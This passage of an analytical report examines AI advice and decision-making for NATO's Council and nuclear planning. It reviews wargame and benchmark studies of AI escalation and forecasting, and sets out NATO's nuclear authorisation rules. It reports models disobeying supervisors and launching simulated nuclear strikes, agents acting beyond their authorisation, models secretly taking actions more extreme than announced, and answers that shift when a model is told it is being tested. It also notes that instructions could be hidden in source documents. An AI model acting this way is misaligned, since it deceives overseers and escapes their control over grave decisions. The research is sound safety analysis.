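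Researchers have begun to run experiments in which AI models take the place of governments. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a repeated game based on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The probability of war was 16.3 percentage points higher in a multipolar version of the game. If the number of players matters that much, results from groups of three may not apply to NATO's 32 members. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of AI agents in trade negotiations, comes with a statement that its simplified setting is not intended for real policy recommendations.

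AI mediation looks more useful before ambassadors meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for the preparatory stage of mediation, when each side works out what it wants. The system was tested on a conflict between roommates, which is very different from a Council negotiation, but delegations do the same kind of preparation. A government could use such a tool privately to prepare its position without sharing secrets with anyone, and the human mediators would stay in place.

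A mediator that took a more active part would face more suspicion. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports a study in which 12 university students tried an AI mediator in a scripted disagreement and then helped to design a better one. The students valued its neutrality, but the more it guided or challenged a team, the more its neutrality and accountability came into question. A study of 12 students is weak evidence about governments, but governments have much more at stake and would probably be at least as suspicious, especially if a company from one Ally had built the mediator.

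### Would people accept it?

There appears to be no published survey on whether voters, ministers or diplomats in NATO countries would accept a Council decision made by an AI. Gilli cited no data when he said, in a discussion among experts, that people hesitate to give up control. Players in the study by Zhu and colleagues preferred an Advisor to a Delegate, which fits his view, but they were trading chips. People might be more reluctant to give up control, or more eager to, if the decision were about war.

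A useful survey would separate the roles AI could have. It could describe the same NATO operation to everyone, but tell some respondents that ministers had decided alone, some that ministers had followed an AI's recommendation, and others that the AI had decided. It would also need to ask what people thought after the operation had gone wrong, since that is when a government has to answer for it. Officials would need a separate survey, because they know the procedure and have careers to protect.

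Even clear results would not show what governments would do. The Greek government let the Kosovo campaign go ahead despite its voters' opposition. Ministers could also accept more AI than their voters wanted, particularly in the parts of the process that voters never see. Or they could keep their veto over NATO's decisions even if most of the public trusted a machine to make them.

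## Are the systems reliable enough?

Even a system that all 32 governments trusted could give bad advice. An ambassador who receives a wrong estimate of an attack may have only hours to notice the error and little to check it against, whereas an official who receives the wrong papers on undersea cables can search again. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises since Gilli raised his technical doubts in 2020, and can now describe more precisely where the models fail.

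### Which problems would better models solve?

Better models should give more consistent answers and be harder to fool with crude tricks. But they cannot increase the small number of real crises or determine what governments want from them.

Machine learning finds patterns in examples, and there are very few examples of the Council's hardest decisions. Allies have seldom asked for consultations under Article 4, and no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear use. A language model can partly make up for this by drawing on what people have written about strategy, but the shortage also makes testing harder. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some truth to compare it with. Engineers can test a cable detector on a thousand real faults, but they don't have a thousand real attacks on an Ally to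 measure how often an AI adviser recommends the right response. Past crises are a poor substitute because a language model's training data probably includes how they ended.

A related weakness is brittleness, a term that *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses for a sharp fall in performance outside the conditions a system trained on, even when a person would think the change irrelevant. The paper is mainly about weapons, which are already hard to test properly in peacetime. A system making decisions for the Council would be harder to test, because the Council cannot rehearse its next crisis the way an army can try out a targeting system in the desert before sending it there.

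Language models also give unstable answers. A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different recommendations. Recommendations can also vary with the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on three scenarios in four languages, running each combination 30 times. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two foreign ministries might therefore get different advice from the same model because their officials wrote in different languages. Engineers can make a model more consistent by changing a setting, or by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

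Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, because its knowledge is stored in a vast set of numbers that, as Lin explains, people generally cannot translate into rules they understand. A language model will write an explanation if an official asks, but *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which such explanations left out the cues that had changed the answer. This problem could get worse as models improve, since readers have less reason to doubt a better-written explanation.

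In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that nuclear inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off. They contrast this with AI, where no comparable instrument can detect beforehand that a model will give dangerous advice.

An adversary could tamper with what a system reads. PM-ADM would draw on open sources, so a hostile state could plant false reports about who owned the ship above a broken cable, or hide instructions to the software in a document. Developers can train models to ignore hidden instructions, and better models will probably detect clumsy forgeries. Both models and human analysts would have much more trouble detecting a plausible lie that every available source repeated.

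A system can also understand a crisis correctly and pursue the wrong goal. Companies train language models to produce answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, but a government under attack may want something else. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations from 2025 in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. In 2026 developers reported that some of their advanced agents had taken actions they were not authorised to take. More capable models may follow instructions better, but they may also be better at getting round restrictions. The 32 governments would first have to agree on the system's instructions.

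### The first wargames

The experiments of 2024 are now dated. In one of the best known, by Rivera and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of invented countries while a language model worked out the consequences of their choices. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A team led by Max Lamparth compared models with national security experts in a US–China exercise and found that the models could be more aggressive.

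Developers have long since replaced those models, but a 2025 study of 12 newer ones found similar behaviour, and stronger reasoning did not remove it. Two larger 2026 studies give a better idea of how more recent models behave.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, so the more realistic concern is the advice those people receive. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. Three of the seven researchers work at CSIS, and two of them, Reynolds and Atalan, had earlier criticised NATO's plans for AI. The other four work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the field. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as the developer of Defense Llama, a military AI system.

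Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, drawing on research into past crises but removing the details that would identify them. In 76 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and the model had to recommend one of five options:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force.

The other 75 scenarios covered arms control, whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and what to do when another state seeks them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by varying which country the model was advising and, in some versions, adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every question five times, randomly reordering the options each time.

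Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in a crisis in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to 43 percent of the crisis questions, with a range from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78 percent were to questions that it also gave a non-nuclear answer to in another run. An ambassador who asked DeepSeek once and was advised to make a nuclear threat would therefore probably have received a non-nuclear answer as well after asking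 a few more times.

Consistent models were not always restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose "no escalation" most often, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

The advice depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of the answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes took these into account. In a small set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. France's rate of nuclear threats or use was close to Russia's. One model could therefore give the three nuclear-armed Allies different recommendations about the same events.

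The person who writes the question also has some influence on the answer. When the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

A model's behavior in crisis scenarios poorly predicted its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The NPG normally works on policy and planning, so a test that covered only crises would miss most of what its ministers discuss.

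The benchmark doesn't specify correct answers. It also has no answers from human experts, so it can't show whether officials would have been more consistent than the models. The researchers left the models' usual randomness on, and turning it down would probably have made the answers agree more often without improving the advice.

For the Council, the biggest omission is that the models could not recommend consulting allies, asking for more information or sending a private signal. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, an option a diplomat might well have wanted too.

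### Payne's simulated crises

In the benchmark, a model gives one answer and never has to respond to its consequences. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play out whole crises against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

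On each turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action, and then privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and revealed the change only to the side whose action it had replaced.

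At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons, and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. If time pressure was the cause, a model that seemed safe in tests without a deadline could give very different advice when the Council faced one.

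The models also misled one another. When little was at stake, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once the conflict became more serious, most of its actions went further than announced. In the Council, an agent that negotiated this way could damage the trust that makes a government willing to let a partner's text pass.

The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that held back while its opponent escalated lost ground. A large enough lead ended the game, whereas real governments don't win a crisis by reaching a certain score. The briefings added to the pressure by giving one leader a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

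All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule escalated its choice to all-out war. Those two games are better evidence about accidents than about what GPT-5.2 would recommend.

### What can a game show about advice to the Council?

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its crisis answers in the benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Even so, the role, the rules and the available options seem to have mattered at least as much as which model was used.

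A third design, used in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), produced milder results. The study gave six models four exercises that US universities had run with groups of students. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, and the second-round agreement was not clearly better than chance.

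Agreement was lowest in an exercise about the Arctic, which included a dispute between the United States and the European Union over Greenland. This is a concern because an adviser to the Council would have to understand similar disputes. But each role had only one group of students, and another group might have disagreed with the first just as much.

Telling a model that it is taking a test can change the result. Chupilkin asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. In half the trials, he added one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. Every model's rating fell, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models when it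 was added.

Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. They changed mainly by giving less weight to success and public support, and they showed no clear general increase in concern for civilians. The danger for NATO is that inspectors who announce a safety test could approve a system that gives quite different advice in use.

Games are a good way to find faults in a system before anyone relies on it. They can reveal, for example, that a model changes its nuclear advice when someone repeats the question or adds a deadline. But no game has shown how often such a system would lead the Council into a bad decision. In Payne's simulation, the models' choices took effect with no one to question them. At NATO, staff would compare the advice with other analysis, ambassadors would ask about it, and any single government could block the decision. Those steps might stop a bad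 recommendation, or people might accept it because they trusted the machine too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

None of the studies included 32 governments debating a recommendation, and Payne lists alliances as a subject for later work. The researchers also tested general-purpose models, whereas PM-ADM would combine language software with databases and formal rules. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system set up for a particular use may behave differently from its underlying model.

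### How much is an alarm worth?

Even if an AI system were excellent at detecting attacks, governments would still have a political judgement to make. Warning of an attack might seem better suited to AI than political advice, because an attack is either under way or it isn't.

Suppose a system that watches for attacks on an Ally detects 99 percent of them and has a 0.1 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a week without an attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

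Now suppose a hostile state has massed troops on the border, and the chance of an attack in a given week is 1 in 100. With the same detector, 10,000 such weeks would again bring 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about 10 false ones. About 91 percent of the alarms would be real.

The odds of an attack, meaning the chance that it is happening divided by the chance that it isn't, show why. An alarm is 990 times as likely in a week with an attack as in a week without one (0.99 divided by 0.001). It therefore multiplies the odds by 990, whatever they were before:

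odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × 990

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91% |

Statisticians call the probability of an attack before the alarm the prior. No sensor can measure it, because it depends on what another government wants, whether its troops are there for an exercise, and what it thinks NATO would do in response. Ambassadors disagree about these things. An Ally on Russia's border might put the prior at 1 in 100, and one on the Atlantic at 1 in 100,000. After the same alarm, the first would be 91 percent sure of an attack and the second 1 percent sure, and both would have calculated correctly. If the designers built one prior into the software, they would settle that disagreement before the governments had discussed it.

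Even if engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm in the calm period would be right only about 9 percent of the time. Detecting every attack instead of 99 percent of them would barely change the result. The false-alarm rate would also be hard to confirm, because a 0.1 percent chance each week means an average of one false alarm in about 19 years. The rate would probably rise during a crisis, when an adversary's exercises look most like preparations for war, so the figure of 91 percent may be too high.

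A second warning system would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both raised an alarm in the calm period, the chance of an attack would rise from 1 percent after the first alarm to about 91 percent after the second. But two systems that use the same data can make the same mistake. In November 1979, an operational computer in the American nuclear command system ran a training tape, which produced a false warning of an attack. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the sensors. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack would.

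### Could AI still judge better than people?

Most of the models in these experiments are already out of date, and forecasting results suggest that newer ones are improving quickly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The test uses events that have not happened yet, so no model can have had access to the answers when it estimates their probability. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy.

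The score is based on the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Based on that trend, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably already done so.

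Other results suggest the same. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At least one Ally has already tried AI forecasting services. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

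Some forecasters dispute that AI systems have caught up with humans. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026: What 11 analyses say* notes that Metaculus's leaderboard still ranked its professional forecasters above individual AI systems.

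A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies takes a middle position in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), saying that an AI can do a week's research in half an hour but is sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapplies probability. The forecaster sees the tournament results as more like exhibition matches than strict contests.

The Council also needs to forecast the effects of its own decisions. Ambassadors want to know what will happen if they send ships to a damaged cable, and whether the ships would cause it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before it appeared, AI did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

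AI forecasts could help governments set the prior probability of an attack that they use to judge an alarm, but these tests are a poor measure of skill at predicting very rare events. Suppose a forecaster puts the weekly chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000. On a simple squared-error score, this mistake worsens the forecaster's score by about one-millionth of a point on average. The institute earlier reported a gap of 0.017 points between superforecasters and the best models, which is about 17,000 times as large. Yet in the alarm example, the same mistake would lead a government to think an alarm had a 50 percent chance of being real when the true chance was 1 percent.

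The fair comparison is between AI and real human advisers, who also make mistakes. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq partly by claiming that it had stockpiles of banned weapons, which inspectors never found. Governments before the First World War underestimated their opponents' resolve, a pattern that Payne also saw in GPT-5.2. Officials, like models, can be overconfident and give incomplete reasons for their advice. A system that had processed every report might remind ministers of evidence against their favoured theory.

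Human judgement may have advantages that a forecasting score does not measure. Lin writes that decisions about nuclear weapons call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. Payne suggests that models may escalate partly because they lack the fear that affected Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both arguments are reasons to want a person to weigh AI advice, though neither rules out using it.

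The Council has some protection from human error because 32 governments are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. In 2003, for example, three Allies doubted the US case against Iraq. If every government relied on the same model, an error in it could mislead them all, and perhaps none would see a reason to object.

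## Who decides on nuclear use, and what could AI change?

Before NATO used a nuclear weapon, governments would have to make three kinds of decision. In peacetime, defence ministers in the NPG set nuclear policy and guide planning. In a war, the NPG would decide whether NATO should carry out a particular nuclear mission. The US president or the British prime minister would decide whether to release the weapon. An AI system could take over one of these decisions without controlling the others.

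Suppose Russia exploded a small nuclear weapon over an Allied air base, and SACEUR wanted to respond with an American bomb stored in Italy. Planners would probably have prepared options for such a strike long before. The 31 members of the NPG would have to agree to the mission, and the president would have to release the bomb. If an Italian crew were to drop it, the Italian government would also have to let the aircraft take off.

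### Who can release a weapon?

The United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the nuclear bombs it stores in Europe, according to NATO's account of its nuclear policy, updated in May 2026. The bombs have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised use. A British defence minister told the House of Lords in 1980 that only the president or a constitutionally designated successor could decide to release an American weapon (Hansard, 1980).

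The prime minister decides whether Britain uses its nuclear weapons. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told parliament that the July 2025 agreement between Britain and France to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely would not change this, according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. Britain has assigned its nuclear forces to NATO since 1962 but kept ultimate authority over them. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that people still dispute whether Britain could find its targets without American help, or would launch if the United States objected.

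Britain announced in June 2025 that it would also buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which Allied aircraft can carry American bombs (quoted in Webber 2025, written for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility). The prime minister could order those aircraft to take off, but only the US president could release the bombs.

### Does NATO still require both approvals?

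According to a February 2022 NATO factsheet, quoted in Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?*, a nuclear mission needs both the NPG's "explicit political approval" and authorisation by the US president and the British prime minister. Read literally, this rule would let the prime minister block the use of an American bomb. NATO may have meant only that each leader authorises their own country's weapons, but it did not say so.

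The 2026 account does not repeat the 2022 requirement. It says Allies keep political control of NATO's nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances", and describes the NPG as the forum for consultation and decisions in peacetime, crisis and conflict. NATO had already used similar language about political control in a 2020 factsheet. It does not appear to have announced dropping the requirement, so the newer account may simply be less detailed.

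The change in wording matters because "political control" could mean either the power to refuse a mission or only a chance to comment on it. NATO also says that an adversary has to contend with decisions made by the alliance and, separately, by the United States, the United Kingdom and France. That warning makes sense only if the three countries could act without NATO's approval.

### Credibility against consensus

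Majnemer, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues that NATO cannot fully have both a credible nuclear threat and a real Allied veto. If Russia thinks 31 governments must agree before NATO responds, it may doubt that a response will come. If the United States can respond without them, the threat is more credible, but Allies may end up in a nuclear exchange they opposed.

With 31 governments each able to veto a strike, agreement could be unlikely even if each would probably consent. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 53 percent (0.98^31). With a 95 percent chance each, it would be about 20 percent. The true chance could be much higher, because real governments influence one another and a reluctant one may stay silent rather than object alone. But Majnemer thinks the NPG might fail to agree even after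 a Russian nuclear strike, because some Allies would prefer a conventional response.

Whether Allies have a veto depends on the kind of control they have. Positive control is the ability to cause a weapon to be used, and negative control is the ability to prevent its use. Using a 2023 estimate, Majnemer counts roughly 100 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye. Only the United States has positive control over them. The other Allies have some negative control, but how much depends on what they contribute.

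An Ally that hosts no nuclear bombs has little leverage over nuclear use. Several such Allies, including Poland, Denmark, Hungary and the Czech Republic, support nuclear missions with conventional forces, for example by refuelling aircraft or attacking air defences. They could withhold this help if the Nuclear Planning Group refused approval, but the United States could use its own forces instead, and some Allies might help anyway.

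### What can a host country stop?

Allies that host American nuclear weapons have stronger claims, some of them in writing. Italy agreed with the United States in 1962 that both governments would have to consent before anyone used the weapons stored there. Canada, which hosted American weapons until 1984, got a similar clause in 1963, although consultation was required only "where practical". Lester Pearson, soon to be prime minister, had promised Canadians that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". In 1965, the two countries agreed that the commander of North America's air defences could proceed without Canada's approval in certain emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on another Ally.

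Other host agreements are still secret. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the countries most directly affected by a nuclear strike, including the one whose territory the weapons would come from and the one whose forces would deliver them. This gave them more influence but no formal veto.

A host's practical power depends on who flies the aircraft. At Ghedi in northern Italy, Italian crews would deliver the 10 to 15 bombs that Majnemer cites, and Rome could order them to stay on the ground. At Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would deliver another 20 to 30. American crews would also deliver the 20 to 30 bombs at Incirlik in Türkiye, but Türkiye does not let the United States base the aircraft there permanently, so they would have to fly in during a crisis.

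A host country determined to stop a strike could close its airspace or block the movement of aircraft and personnel. The United States could respond by using different aircraft or flying the bombs out, and nobody knows how far either government would go. Majnemer doubts that hosts have a full veto, but they have much more power to obstruct a strike than other non-nuclear Allies.

They might well use it. Majnemer cites a survey in which majorities of German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. None of the five host countries is on NATO's front line with Russia, so their governments may worry more about escalation than Poland or the Baltic states do.

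### What the Allies left vague

During the Cold War, the United States refused to give Allies a formal collective veto over nuclear use. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022) uses declassified documents to trace how NATO tried, but never fully managed, to settle who would decide. A clear procedure would have exposed the disagreement between Allies who wanted a say and an American government that wanted to act quickly.

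In 1962 the Allies adopted the Athens Guidelines, which made consultation depend on the kind of attack. If the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons first, there would be very little time to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, NATO expected that the Allies would consult. A nuclear decision would be subject to prior consultation in the Council only after a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not stop.

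In 1980 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that Britain and the United States had committed themselves to consulting "time and circumstances permitting". An MP had asked who would decide whether time and circumstances permitted it, and Pym replied that revealing the details would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1980).

Several people proposed ways to make a collective decision faster. In 1963, the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five countries should decide by majority vote in wartime. Under his plan, the United States and Britain could have been outvoted on the use of nuclear weapons, which Michaels considers scarcely credible. NATO's Secretary General had proposed weighted voting in 1962, but Washington rejected it.

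In 1968 NATO's staff sent governments a questionnaire about who should make the final decision on nuclear use and how. Every member of the alliance's nuclear group except the United States replied, and they agreed that governments should be able to express their views but that the country owning the weapon would decide. When Canadian and British representatives suggested letting the Council or the Defence Planning Committee veto a strike after the US president had released the weapons, American officials objected that an enemy could paralyse NATO by destroying a single channel of communication. Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting in 1974 that consultation did not aim to produce a collective view.

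According to a British government document, the procedure by 1983 began with a request from a senior NATO commander to all the member governments and the Council. If time allowed, they would send their views to Washington and London, which would decide and inform the others. The NPG had no substantive part in this because its work was limited to peacetime policy. NATO now describes the NPG as a forum for decisions in crisis and conflict, which is a wider role than Michaels found in the Cold War records.

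NATO practised the procedure, with mixed results. Senior politicians often didn't take part. In a 1968 exercise, a participant noticed how much effort went into getting staff officers to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve a strike. In a 1975 exercise, messages took long enough to worry American officials, and commanders had to send warnings before their requests.

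A language model could write that sort of request very well, but the people who read the request in 1968 at least knew that a colleague with a purpose had written it. A model could also help a minister separate what the commander knew from what the commander wanted, but only if someone asked it to and the facts were available elsewhere.

Michaels concludes that NATO protected its unity in peacetime but made chaos probable in a war. Majnemer points out that deterrence and unity both held anyway. Leaving the procedure vague may therefore have been reasonable. The procedure would be harder to keep vague if NATO used software to run it, because programmers would have to specify whose approval was needed, how long to wait for it and what to do if a government did not answer. Allies might prefer to keep software out of that part of the process rather than answer those questions.

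### What ministers agreed in June 2026

The NPG's most recent public statement followed its ministers' meeting on 18 June 2026 (NATO, 2026). In it, the ministers make promises on modernisation and planning and reaffirm that they will share the responsibilities and risks. The statement does not mention AI or the procedure for authorising nuclear use, so it does not settle who approves a strike.

The statement belongs to peacetime policy and planning, but it may have consequences for a crisis. Kiến Thức's *NATO gửi thông điệp tới Nga trong tuyên bố hạt nhân* reports that an unnamed senior NATO official called it the NPG's first ministerial statement since 2007 and said the aim included planning and communications that would let Allies decide at the right speed. This is one official's explanation, reported second-hand, and it does not commit NATO to using AI. NATO (2026) announced that the High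 Level Group, which advises the NPG, met again in Helsinki on 21 October.

Faster communication would address part of Majnemer's dilemma. If 31 governments can receive a request, understand it and reply within an hour, the United States has less reason to claim there was no time to consult, but the speed would not help if one of those governments refused the request.

### What could an AI inside the NPG control?

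If an AI system had the authority to give the NPG's approval, that approval would not release a weapon. But it could make a strike more likely by showing the president that the alliance supported the strike, and by opening the way for conventional military help from other Allies.

A "no" from the same system would have less physical effect than its formal role suggests. The mission would lack NATO's approval, and some Allies would probably withhold their aircraft. The United States could still strike with its own forces if it was willing to break the 2022 rule and accept the damage to the alliance. The British prime minister could also order a submarine to launch without the NPG's approval.

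An AI system used by a national government could sometimes control more than one used in the NPG. If software decided for the Italian government whether its crews would take off from Ghedi, it could stop those aircraft, though not the American ones at Aviano. Software that decided for the US president whether to release nuclear weapons would have far more power than software that replaced the entire NPG, so it would be misleading to say that an AI in the NPG had its finger on the nuclear button.

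AI could have much more influence over planning, where ministers usually approve general guidance and leave the details to experts. It could help planners compare aircraft, routes, targets and likely casualties, and might leave out an option that avoided a city. A president with only minutes to decide would later be choosing from plans that AI had helped write, even if people had approved every one.

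An AI agent could also summarise the Allies' views for the president. Under the 1983 procedure, the nuclear powers were supposed to hear those views before deciding. An agent could collect 31 replies and reduce them to a page in seconds, which might allow consultation in a crisis that would once have been too short for it. But if 28 governments supported the Italian mission and Italy, Germany and Belgium opposed it, a summary of "broad support with some reservations" would match the count and still badly mislead the president, because it would hide that Italy, which was supplying the crew, had refused.

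### What have governments promised about human control?

The main public commitments to human control do much more to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons than of the advice given beforehand. None expressly covers consultation among Allies.

| Commitment | Launch | Advice to leaders | Alliance consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Not expressly |
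| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Yes, for carrying out the president's decision | No | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | Partly, through command systems | Not expressly |

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in 2022, when they promised at a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the pledge covers at least some warning and advice as well as the launch order. The pledge does not exclude AI from that work, and the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much a person must do.

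The word "sovereign" suggests that the pledge covers national decisions rather than the NPG's. A lawyer could reasonably argue that NATO's view is critical to informing the president, so people must also control how NATO forms it. But the governments that made the pledge did not say this, and the other 29 Allies did not make the pledge. If Italy let software decide whether its crews could fly, the pledge would apply only to the extent that those crews were carrying out an American decision.

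In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. The agreement was a political statement with no means of inspection. A leader who followed an AI's recommendation within a minute of reading it would still have made the decision, so doing this would not obviously break the agreement.

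Congress put a narrower commitment into American law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. The policy doesn't address how the president reaches that decision, and it is weaker than a ban with penalties.

A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications called for human control of these systems, including the decision to use a weapon. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and many other Allies abstained. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it would not have bound them even if they had supported it. The votes show that Allies have no common position on international rules in this area. They do not show that the three countries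 want to automate launch, which would contradict their own pledge.

NATO's commitment to political control "at all times" may be the best protection for consultation, although it does not mention AI. Governments that had delegated their approval to software could hardly claim to be exercising control at the time of the decision. They could claim to have exercised control earlier, when they approved the software, and NATO's public wording does not address that argument.

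### The case for AI in warning and planning

Few specialists want a machine to launch nuclear weapons, but many see uses for AI in the work around that decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews the arguments. AI can process far more sensor data than people can, so it might detect a real attack sooner and recognise more false alarms. Either could give leaders more time to think. AI could also look for weaknesses in a country's own command systems, or search satellite images for hidden nuclear sites to help governments check compliance with an arms agreement.

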